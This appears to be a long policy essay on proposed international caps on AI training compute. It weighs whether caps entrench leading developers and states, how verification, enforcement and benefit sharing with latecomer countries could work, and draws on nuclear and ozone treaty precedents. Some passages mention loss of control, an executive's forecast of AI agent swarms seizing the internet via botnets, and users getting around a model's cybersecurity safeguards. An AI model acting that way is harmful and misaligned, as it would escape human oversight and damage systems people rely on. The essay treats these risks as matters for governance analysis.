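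A country's real loss would therefore be the chance to match the closed models that leaders built before the cap, or to overtake the leaders later. In the meantime the country would depend on foreign systems, and a foreign government can cut off access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Nearly all of these countries would depend on foreign systems even without a cap. Phenomenal World (2025), an online journal of political economy, describes the Trump administration's aim as exporting the whole American "technology stack" of chips, data storage and models. But a cap would make this dependence harder to escape, because no amount of local investment could lawfully produce a model as good as the best pre-cap ones until methods improved enough.

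Developing countries have mostly complained about their lack of access to AI rather than about caps on training. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy concentrates on skills, data and local computing capacity, and an African summit in Kigali in 2025 announced a $60 billion fund for such purposes. The G77, which negotiates for more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, has pressed for technology transfer and help with training people. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 made wider access to AI resources one of its main themes.

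Governments making these demands for access, chips and a voice in the rules have not taken a position on a cap. They could support one if it slowed the leaders and came with computing power for them, or oppose it as one more rule written elsewhere.

China often speaks for these countries, but it complains about the same subjects. When Guo condemned the American chip rule in January 2025, he said it deprived developing countries, "including China", of their right to technological progress (Xinhua's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*). In June 2026 his colleague Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). At the BRICS summit in New Delhi that September, President Xi offered an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to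 ANI's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*.

These offers could reduce dependence on American companies but increase dependence on Chinese ones. In July, a Chinese broadcaster asked the foreign ministry about claims that Beijing was courting the Global South to gain dominance in AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026)). The MIRI draft would also make China's role as a spokesman awkward, because China would help decide what the countries it spoke for were allowed to train.

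### Who could break the rule

Scher and colleagues would start the Executive Council with only two members to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". The council could admit other states that have significant power or "specific leverage" over AI, but they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. The Netherlands has such leverage because it is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. So do South Korea and Japan, which supply memory chips and manufacturing equipment. Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves, but China does not recognise it as a state and would be very unlikely to let it join as one. India and Brazil have large populations but little leverage of this kind.

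Verification would be unequal as well. The draft lets both founders rely on their own intelligence, and coalition countries would find hidden chips through their spy agencies, supply records and power consumption. The United States and China could check each other's claims, but Kenya or Indonesia could verify very little about either and would have to trust the technical body, whose leading members would be the countries they were trying to check.

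The founders could also approve exceptions that each other's industries wanted, and no other member could object effectively. Their rivalry gives the other members some protection, because each founder would worry about what the other might do with an exception. That protection would be much weaker if relations between the two improved.

Punishment would be the most unequal part of a cap. The draft would let governments impose sanctions or destroy AI infrastructure, and the record of nuclear enforcement suggests how they would use those powers. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions but no such attack.

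On that pattern, the UAE or Brazil would have to take a threat against its data centers seriously, while nuclear-armed France and India would have less to fear from one. The United States and China would have little to fear except from each other. If one exceeded the cap, the other could impose sanctions, risk a war, or end the agreement for everyone by resuming its own training. The main deterrent for each would be the prospect of losing the agreement, which might be enough as long as both thought the agreement was in their interest. Smaller states would have to comply even after they decided it no longer served them.

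The United Nations would be fairer for writing a cap than for enforcing one. All 193 members can speak in the AI dialogue that the General Assembly created in 2025, but the dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its mandate excludes military uses. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Using the UN as the main channel, as Beijing proposes, would therefore protect all five from punishment, instead of only the United States and China.

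### Compared with an uncapped race

Defenders of a cap can answer that a race would leave most of these states further behind, as it left the follower in the earlier example. The rising price of a frontier run supports this argument. If a run of 10^27 FLOP cost $1 billion at the start, runs grew fivefold a year, and chips kept doubling in speed per dollar every two years, a frontier run after three years would be 125 times larger and cost about $44 billion. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the largest permitted run would by then cost about $350 million. Few governments would pay $44 billion, but India and the European Union could easily afford $350 million, and a group of African governments might manage it with help.

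This answer assumes that the leaders would keep scaling up at that rate, which the smaller run for GPT-5 makes uncertain. It also assumes that followers could buy chips. A cheap run would be no use to a country that export controls barred from importing the hardware, and a treaty that left those controls in place would fail the states it was supposed to help. Finally, it assumes that both leading powers would obey the cap long enough for others to reach it.

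The price of a run also matters less to a government that has no plans to train a frontier model. A ministry of health in Malawi would want a good, cheap model that works in Chichewa. It might do better in a race, because prices for any given ability keep falling and open-weight developers keep publishing stronger models. Under a cap of 10^27, it would get most of the same improvement for a few years, since open developers could still train larger models. Under a cap of 10^24 with research on methods restricted, the models the ministry could download might hardly improve. The limits on research and the right to keep using open models would matter more to such a country than its distance from the frontier.

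## If a cap does preserve a lead, is that a reason to reject it?

A person can accept that a cap would keep some followers behind and still support it, just as most people support safety trials for new drugs although the trials favour established drug companies. The defenders' argument has four steps:

1. The danger lies in models more capable than today's.
2. It falls on everyone, whoever builds them.
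3. A ceiling on training would stop anyone from building them.
4. Stopping the frontier is therefore the purpose, and a preserved ranking is a cost to weigh against the danger avoided.

If the steps hold, they justify limiting how capable the best model may be, but not keeping followers below that limit or letting the leaders grow rich from the protection it gives them.

### Where the danger lies and who bears it

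Amodei's case for more time rests partly on the July attack on Hugging Face, which he concedes did minimal damage. In September he wrote that a swarm of more capable AI agents with the same faults might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but it explains why he changed his mind about a pause. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger.

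Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, says in The Contrarian's interview *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?* that AI can already help terrorists or hostile states create new pathogens and cyber weapons. If she is right, a cap that leaves today's models on sale would not reduce that danger, and leading developers would keep both their lead and a dangerous product.

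In *The Closing Window*, Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to help build the next generation of models across the industry. The leaders' best models may therefore already be close to meeting Barnett's definition. If one met it, Barnett would want governments to monitor how its developer used the model, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. A defender of caps who takes the danger seriously may have to support restricting the leaders' existing models as well as everyone's future ones.

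The second step is most plausible for loss of control, since a system that nobody controls could harm its developer's country as easily as any other. Scher and colleagues write that dangerous development "by anyone anywhere threatens everyone everywhere". Amodei wrote in November that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". If Amodei is right, a careful developer's lead is itself a protection. Scher and colleagues would answer that care would not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to align very advanced systems. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good practice can make the risks small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place.

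Some readers care most about which state leads. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. On that view, a cap's effect on the ranking of states cannot be treated as a side effect, and a cap that let a hostile state catch up would be worse than one that kept the current ranking.

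According to Barnett, the third step requires that dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can watch, and that models below the cap stay harmless. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, so a high cap might allow dangerous models and a low one might be much stricter than necessary. Lower caps leave a wider safety margin, but they also hold followers further below the leaders' existing models.

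### How much danger would justify a halt?

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower chance, and all these estimates are judgements.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on estimates of AI's risks and benefits. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives on average across the possible outcomes. But Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and about 60 million people die each year. If a halt postponed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths.

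| Length of halt | Lives lost through delay | Chance of extinction at which the halt breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 million | 0.15% |
| 10 years | 60 million | 1.5% |
| 30 years | 180 million | 4.5% |

Both the half and the tenth are illustrative, and different values would change every row. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting their loss would strengthen the case for a halt. It may overstate the delay too, because the MIRI draft would let medical research with AI continue.

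A preserved lead counts against a cap. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 10% would still favor a ten-year halt unless the lead did harm comparable to hundreds of millions of deaths. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% would reject even a one-year halt that entrenched nobody. Entrenchment therefore decides the matter mainly for people between those positions, or for people who think the lead itself could bring a catastrophe, such as one state dominating all the others.

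### Level, ranking and income

The level of capability, meaning what the best model can do, is separate from the ranking of developers and states and from the income and power the leaders draw from their position. A rule can fix one of these and leave the others free to change.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the summer's slowdown to a motor race under a safety car, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. In Formula One the cars also close up behind the safety car, so the leader keeps first place but loses the gap. A cap at the size of the leaders' present runs would work similarly, as in the earlier example of a leader and a follower.

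Income can change while the level and the ranking stay fixed. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), from a Hungarian business daily, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of that, or 27%, went to serving paying customers, and the remaining $6.5 billion went to training, research, free users and other purposes. A cap would make some of that spending pointless, and if customers kept paying, the saving would go to Anthropic's shareholders. The safety argument does not depend on shareholders keeping that money. A government could cap training runs and also tax the extra profit or stop the leaders from buying their rivals, without making the best model more dangerous.

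Defenders of a cap have one safety reason to care about the ranking. If ten developers reached the ceiling instead of three, more of them could break the rule quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a country with enough chips could build a dangerous system before others could intervene. But the speed of a breach depends largely on how many chips a developer has, and the leaders have the most. This worry would therefore justify reducing the leaders' chips before holding anyone else back.

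### What the proponents want

MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades. They admit it would give up America's technological lead, but they think the halt is worth that loss. Their draft would still keep most developers below the leaders' old models, because they want a wide safety margin for new training and want people to keep using today's AI, which they consider safe.

Rice proposes that Washington and Beijing negotiate a freeze, under which each would order its companies to pause training, development and deployment of their most advanced models. Experts from both countries and elsewhere would then work together on preventing misuse and loss of control, and competition would resume once every new model included their solution.

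Rice's plan uses the frozen ranking as an inducement to sign. She says a freeze has the advantage of "nobody getting ahead and nobody falling behind", so neither power has to fear losing its place by signing. According to WKAR, she still wants America to win the AI race, "provided that the race can be won safely". China is behind, so the freeze would hold it in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it there permanently, and that Washington must be ready to threaten it with trade restrictions. Rice's inducement would work on China only if China believed that the freeze would end.

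Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a July plan that falls between a halt and pacing. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and several companies in several countries would scale up slowly, perhaps over a decade. The plan would put more than one country at the frontier while still letting the frontier advance.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A limit that high would not constrain any developer until one came near it, and the leading developers could widen their lead in the meantime.

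Amodei rejects a halt and wants pacing to buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Keeping the American lead is clearly part of his aim. He fears that not building the technology would leave it to authoritarian powers, and Anthropic has written that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The mention of commercial advantage may be mainly a reassurance to companies whose cooperation he needs, though critics can fairly conclude that he means it.

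Amodei also said any deal with China must either have "ironclad verifiability", WKAR reports, or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten the other side's military survival. He would disagree with proponents who call a preserved ranking an unfortunate side effect, because he would regard the loss of America's lead as a danger in itself.

### What if the freeze never ends?

Objectors fear that governments will call a cap temporary and then keep it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states, had its members decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Rice says her freeze would end when the experts succeeded, but if they failed, AI would have to stop where it is today.

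MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting a halt include a consensus on which alignment methods work for superintelligence. That condition would be hard to meet, since researchers could not test the methods on systems that nobody may build. A determined minority could also block a consensus, and a government whose companies benefit from the halt would have reason to side with that minority. Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year halt might be too short and that leaders could end a long one early. They also admit that the agreement might collapse because of a secret project or a state outside it. Followers therefore face a risk whether the halt lasts or collapses, because a collapse would favour whoever had the most chips.

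A related fear is that leaders would exploit a freeze by charging more or using the best models to gain political influence. Rice does not trust "billionaire tech bros" to regulate themselves, yet her freeze would leave their companies in front. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the first superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but it is much less convincing to a company that depends on a leader's model now and could buy no better one for ten years. The fear of exploitation is much weaker under a cap at the frontier, because followers could do training runs as large as the leaders' and compete on price.

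### Could the leaders just stop?

If the danger lies in the next generation of models and only the leaders can build it, the leaders could refuse to build it without restricting anyone else. Defenders of caps reply that rivals would not slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused and China did not, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That company could then build the next generation itself.

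Companies face the same problem on a shorter timescale. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he called a "very substantial" delay (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

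The claim that rivals will not slow down also suits some of the people who make it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling the new president that America must win the "AI war". Marc Andreessen cited the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety rules.

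ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would reduce the American lead less than most people assume. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. An estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that distillation accounts for the difference of roughly six months. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

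These estimates rest on thin evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. They also weaken if Anthropic is right that its new defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, because Chinese developers who already learned little from American models would lose little if those models came out more slowly.

Even on ChinaTalk's figures, unilateral restraint works better for pacing than for a halt. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and the United States could perhaps secure part of that alone. The decades that MIRI seeks would require everyone to take part. In either case, the reply about rivals justifies only a rule that stops them from going beyond the point where the leaders stopped.

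### Testing a proposal's purpose

Leaders' proposals are better evidence of their sincerity than their assurances, because proposals can show what they would give up. The strongest evidence would be a leader accepting terms that also end its lead, such as taking its old models off the market or letting followers buy enough chips to catch up. A self-imposed delay is weaker evidence. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when its pre-training was due to start, and UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day of the announcement (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*), although an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

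The defenders' argument also implies three requirements for a cap. If the danger lies beyond today's models, followers should be free to reach today's level unless the proponent has a separate safety reason to stop them. If the leaders' existing models can help build dangerous ones, the rule should limit that use too. And if the danger falls on everyone, the leaders should not be the only ones who can change the terms. The Toda Peace Institute makes this last point against Amodei's coalition of democracies, and wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

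| Question | MIRI draft | Rice's freeze | Amodei's pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a leader lose its place? | The United States gives up a growing lead, but its companies keep their old closed models | Not to an American or Chinese rival during the freeze | Yes, to another American company, but the plan tries to keep China behind |
| Could followers reach today's frontier? | Not until the cap is lifted | Not American or Chinese ones | Yes, but Chinese ones would have fewer chips |
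| Does it limit how leaders use the models they have? | It limits post-training but allows use | It stops new releases | A new model must wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next |
| Who could change the terms? | The United States and China | The two governments | American legislators and an agency |

No proposal does well on every question. MIRI's draft would give up the most of America's lead but also hold followers furthest below the frontier. That suggests a concern for safety, but followers would be held back whatever the motive. MIRI could narrow the gap by asking leaders to retire closed models above the cap, though their customers would lose the best tools they have. Amodei's pacing leaves American challengers the most room and does the most to keep China behind. He wants China behind because he considers an authoritarian lead dangerous, so a critic would have to dispute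 that judgement to change his mind.

A leading developer's support for a rule also means more if it continues after the developer falls to second place. Google's best model briefly overtook Anthropic's in the autumn, and Amodei still published his second call for pacing on 30 November. But Anthropic was back in front by then, so his support would be better tested if the company fell behind for a year.

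## What could latecomers be offered, and would they believe it?

Even a cap that protected everyone would burden some states more than others, and a latecomer could fairly ask for something in return. Policy researchers call such compensation benefit sharing, in which leaders commit to giving others access to AI systems or computing power, a share of revenue, or a say in decisions. The MIRI draft offers little of it. Scher and colleagues suggest in a single sentence that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join. Older treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer made firmer offers, and governments have had decades to judge their value.

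*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of benefits that leaders could share: the means of building AI, access to finished systems, and money. When China and India attacked the nuclear test bans, they instead wanted the leaders to give up part of their advantage and to stop deciding the rules without them. A serious offer to latecomers would probably have to include both.

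### Access to models and chips

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV confirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and required members to share equipment and knowledge if they were able to.

Several writers have proposed a similar exchange for AI. Belfield wants an international agency that would inspect AI and promote access to it, and would let only states that follow its safety rules import advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), as Dennis and colleagues describe it, would have the United States lead an alliance of countries that develop AI safely, share its benefits and keep high-risk models from non-members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build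 AI systems for people whom the market serves badly. Governments would fund it jointly, and it would work with local businesses to find out what people need.

These plans respond to the complaint that AI is becoming the privilege of a few countries, which is partly about the price of access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues also calculate that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly, so a subsidy might not be needed for long.

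Article IV has a mixed record. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs projects in about 150 countries and territories, in fields such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. In the early 2020s its technical cooperation fund sought about €90 million a year in voluntary contributions, or roughly €600,000 for each recipient. That money has done some good, but it would be a small reward for giving up a weapon.

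The United Arab Emirates did much better. In 2009 it agreed with Washington not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two steps that can also yield bomb material. A South Korean consortium then built it four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The UAE got a specific benefit on the scale it wanted after giving up a specific ability.

India's case damaged the NPT bargain. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports allowed India to buy reactors and fuel, although it had never joined the treaty and had tested bombs. States that had kept their promise under the treaty could see that India had obtained much the same reward without making one. If leaders sold chips to a large country that refused the cap, smaller members would likewise conclude that a country could get much the same reward without accepting the cap.

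### A share in what the cap forbids

In 1968, engineers expected to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and free natural gas from rock. States without nuclear weapons feared that the five recognised nuclear powers would keep this business for themselves. So in Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the members promised that non-nuclear states would receive the benefits of peaceful explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs.

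No non-nuclear state ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the NPT. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions for economic purposes and the United States 27. But the American explosions that released natural gas also made it radioactive, and the United States had closed its programme by the late 1970s. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, which made all such explosions suspect. The 1996 test ban forbids them, and in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

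For AI, the equivalent would be a jointly owned laboratory allowed to exceed the limit that binds everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues describe several such plans. In Bilge's, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti would reserve training above 10^24 for a consortium. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that the consortium's rules include a mechanism for dividing the benefits fairly among member states. The consortium would also give a say to states that would otherwise have no part in an AI race.

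A share in such a laboratory could be worth more than Article V's promise of peaceful nuclear explosions ever was, because builders could dig a canal with ordinary explosives, but nobody has a substitute for a large general model. On MIRI's estimate that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, the largest run in Bilge's plan would cost about $25 million, or $250,000 each for a hundred states. Staff, security and experiments would add far more, but a group of governments could still afford the total.

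Control of a joint project is harder to share than its cost. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* concedes that fear of misuse may require the consortium to recruit selectively, screening for security as well as expertise. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on vetting anyone who worked there, so a latecomer could be paying for a model that its own scientists could not examine.

Latecomers may be offered more if terms are settled early. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting their cap. States could fix their shares in that project when they sign the cap agreement, before anyone knows what it will be worth or who will have the most bargaining power. If they wait until the cap is about to end, the countries with the most chips and researchers will set the terms.

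### Money and extra time

The most encouraging example for latecomers is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It limited ozone-destroying chemicals that rich countries had used for decades and poorer ones were just beginning to use in refrigerators. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years to comply, but India and China still stayed out. In 1990, governments agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

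Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 2023 they promised another $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Production of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, had nearly ended in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Every UN member has joined the protocol. The money was not the only reason it succeeded. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, and industry had found substitutes it could sell. A cap on AI training would also have trade restrictions, but there would be no substitute for the training runs it ruled out.

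The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI developers would promise in advance to donate part of any profit above a very high threshold, set as a share of world output. Companies might agree because they would be giving away money they did not expect to earn. But even a threshold of 0.1% of world output would be more than $110 billion of profit a year, well above Anthropic's entire revenue. A latecomer that gave up its training plans now could wait a long time for the first payment.

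Such promises are also hard to keep once large sums are at stake. OpenAI originally limited what investors could earn and directed anything above the limit to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring. States are not much more dependable. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries met the UN foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

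A levy on current spending would avoid the wait. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year, and 1% of that would be about $400 million, more than the Multilateral Fund receives from all its donors in a year. Companies would object, but a cap would also spare them the cost of ever larger runs.

Giving latecomers extra time to comply is riskier with AI than it was with ozone. Ozone damage comes from the total amount of chemicals released, so a small country that took ten more years to comply did little harm. A single AI model trained during a grace period might be dangerous. Negotiators could deal with this by letting latecomers exceed a low cap only until they matched the models that the leaders already had.

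Suppose the leader's largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier example, and a newcomer's first run uses 10^24. If the newcomer's runs grow fivefold each year and training methods become three times as efficient each year, it would match the leader's old model after about 2.3 years, with a run of roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP costing about $40 million. If the agreement also stopped research on methods, the newcomer would need almost four years and a run costing about $500 million.

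A grace period of this kind would let latecomers catch up without raising the level of the best model. But it would put several more developers at that level, and regulators would have to judge each model's ability after training. MIRI's researchers want to avoid relying on such judgements, so they would probably reject it.

### Restraint by the leaders

Article VI of the NPT was meant to address the complaint that the nuclear powers kept weapons they forbade to others. The treaty's parties undertook to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but they set no deadline or numerical targets.

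The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. By 2025 the total had fallen to about 12,000. Most of the reduction followed from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, and Article VI probably contributed little. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

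Non-nuclear states have had no way to enforce the promise. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued the nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other states did not accept the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three before reaching the merits. The judges split eight to eight on the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

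The Montreal Protocol handled restraint much better because rich countries had to stop first, by fixed dates, and anyone could see from production figures whether they had. The equivalent for AI would be a date by which leaders had to stop selling closed models that exceed the cap. Miotti's proposed ban on possession would go further. A fixed date would require the leaders to give up far more than an Article VI promise does, so a latecomer could believe it more easily.

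Leaders could make smaller concessions that would each remove an advantage without destroying any model. They could accept the same inspections of their military sites as everyone else, or publish the training methods they now keep secret. Governments that could not persuade their companies to accept a retirement date for their models might at least offer these.

### A vote and the monitoring data

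Under the MIRI draft, members other than the two founders might learn which tests inspectors had run on a model and receive a summary of the results. The Executive Council could also invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but these members could not vote.

The test ban organisation in Vienna shares its findings much more widely. It plans 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, most already working, to detect the tremors, sounds and radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. Its International Data Centre processes the results, and every member state may see the raw data and the analysis, so a country with no satellites or seismologists of its own can receive the same records as the United States. More than 20 stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the treaty was not in force.

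The treaty would also spread votes widely once it took effect. Its Executive Council would have 51 members chosen by region, including ten from Africa. An on-site inspection would need 30 votes, and no state would have a veto. The offer of an equal vote did not persuade India and Pakistan, the states that most wanted to test, to join.

AI monitoring would produce more sensitive data than seismometers do. Records of how chips run could reveal trade secrets, and a list of data centers could help someone plan an attack on them. But members could safely receive much of what they need, such as the number of chips in each country, the size of each declared run, and whether inspectors had found any undeclared runs. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in space with other governments, including China, because a collision would harm everyone. Defenders of a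 cap say a dangerous model would also harm everyone.

The Multilateral Fund's voting rule is a useful model. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund, and a contested decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. For a training cap, a similar rule would stop the leaders from changing the limit alone and stop latecomers from raising it if the leaders judged that too dangerous.

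### Why a latecomer might not believe the promise

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the American government had ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had released both models only that Tuesday, according to Chow's (2026) *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

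Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also called the order disproportionate. But it switched off both models for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

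A latecomer could learn from this that a company can keep a promise of access only while its government consents, since Anthropic objected but obeyed. Access can also be cut off without warning, and for safety reasons, so even a leader that made its promise sincerely might break it. Nobody who supports a cap on safety grounds could ask leaders to promise never to suspend a dangerous model.

American customers lost the models too, which must have put pressure on the government to settle the matter. This protected foreign customers, partly by accident. If companies learn to check each user's nationality, a future government could cut off foreigners while its own businesses kept access.

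Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could end up worse off if leaders withdrew benefits it had planned around. This could happen if it had built a hospital system on a foreign model or let its own AI programme close. They also warn that leaders may attach conditions, such as having to use one company's cloud or a ban on developing competing models. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that rivalry between the United States and China shapes how AI's benefits spread. While the two countries compete for partners, a latecomer can use an offer from one to seek better terms from the other. A cap they ran jointly might end that competition and, in practice, leave smaller states with a single supplier.

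Latecomers could trust an offer of model weights, since no one could take the weights back. But if the cap exists because such models are dangerous, handing over the weights would spread that danger. Leaders could instead offer access that they can withdraw, but latecomers would find it hard to trust that this access would last. Existing open-weight models avoid this problem because their weights are already public, and leaders would give up almost nothing by guaranteeing that everyone may keep using them.

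### Making a promise harder to break

A latecomer could ask for chips up front as compensation. Chips on its own territory are harder to take back than a subscription to remote computing, and inspectors can still check how it uses them. But chips age quickly and need spare parts. Some proposals would also build in remote locks that let the leading states switch the chips off, so the latecomer could still lose the use of them.

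Delivering benefits in stages can fail too. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production, and the United States agreed to organise two power reactors by a target date of 2003 and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. The oil came, often late, but the reactors were only about a third complete when the agreement collapsed amid American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. Each side could say the other had broken its word first. A schedule of small steps that outsiders could check would have made that dispute easier to settle.

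Escrow, in which a third party holds what one side has promised to the other, has worked even between enemies. After the Iran hostage crisis, a 1981 agreement put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account in the Netherlands, from which a tribunal in The Hague could pay American claimants. Americans received more than $2 billion. Iran later let the account fall below the agreed minimum, but by then most of the claimants had been paid.

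The atomic energy agency uses the same idea for reactor fuel. It keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for any member in good standing whose supply fails for political reasons. Donors gave $150 million to set up the reserve. By 2025 no state had needed it, which could mean the reserve deters cut-offs or just that the market worked well.

For AI, the third party could hold copies of the leaders' closed models. Each copy would run on guarded chips in a neutral country and answer members' requests without letting anyone there download the weights. It would keep running if a leader stopped serving a member. But a single successful theft would expose the weights. Hardware that could prevent the hosts themselves from extracting a model still needs much research, so the arrangement would depend on guards and inspectors for some years. The American government would also have to license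 the copies in advance, on terms that a later president could not easily reverse.

A latecomer's best protection may be the right to stop complying. Under the MIRI draft's exit terms, a cheated state that left would lose its large chip clusters, so leaving would hurt it more than the state that cheated it. Under the Montreal Protocol's gentler rule, a developing country may notify the other members that it cannot comply because money or technology has not arrived, and nobody may start proceedings against it until the members have met to consider the matter.

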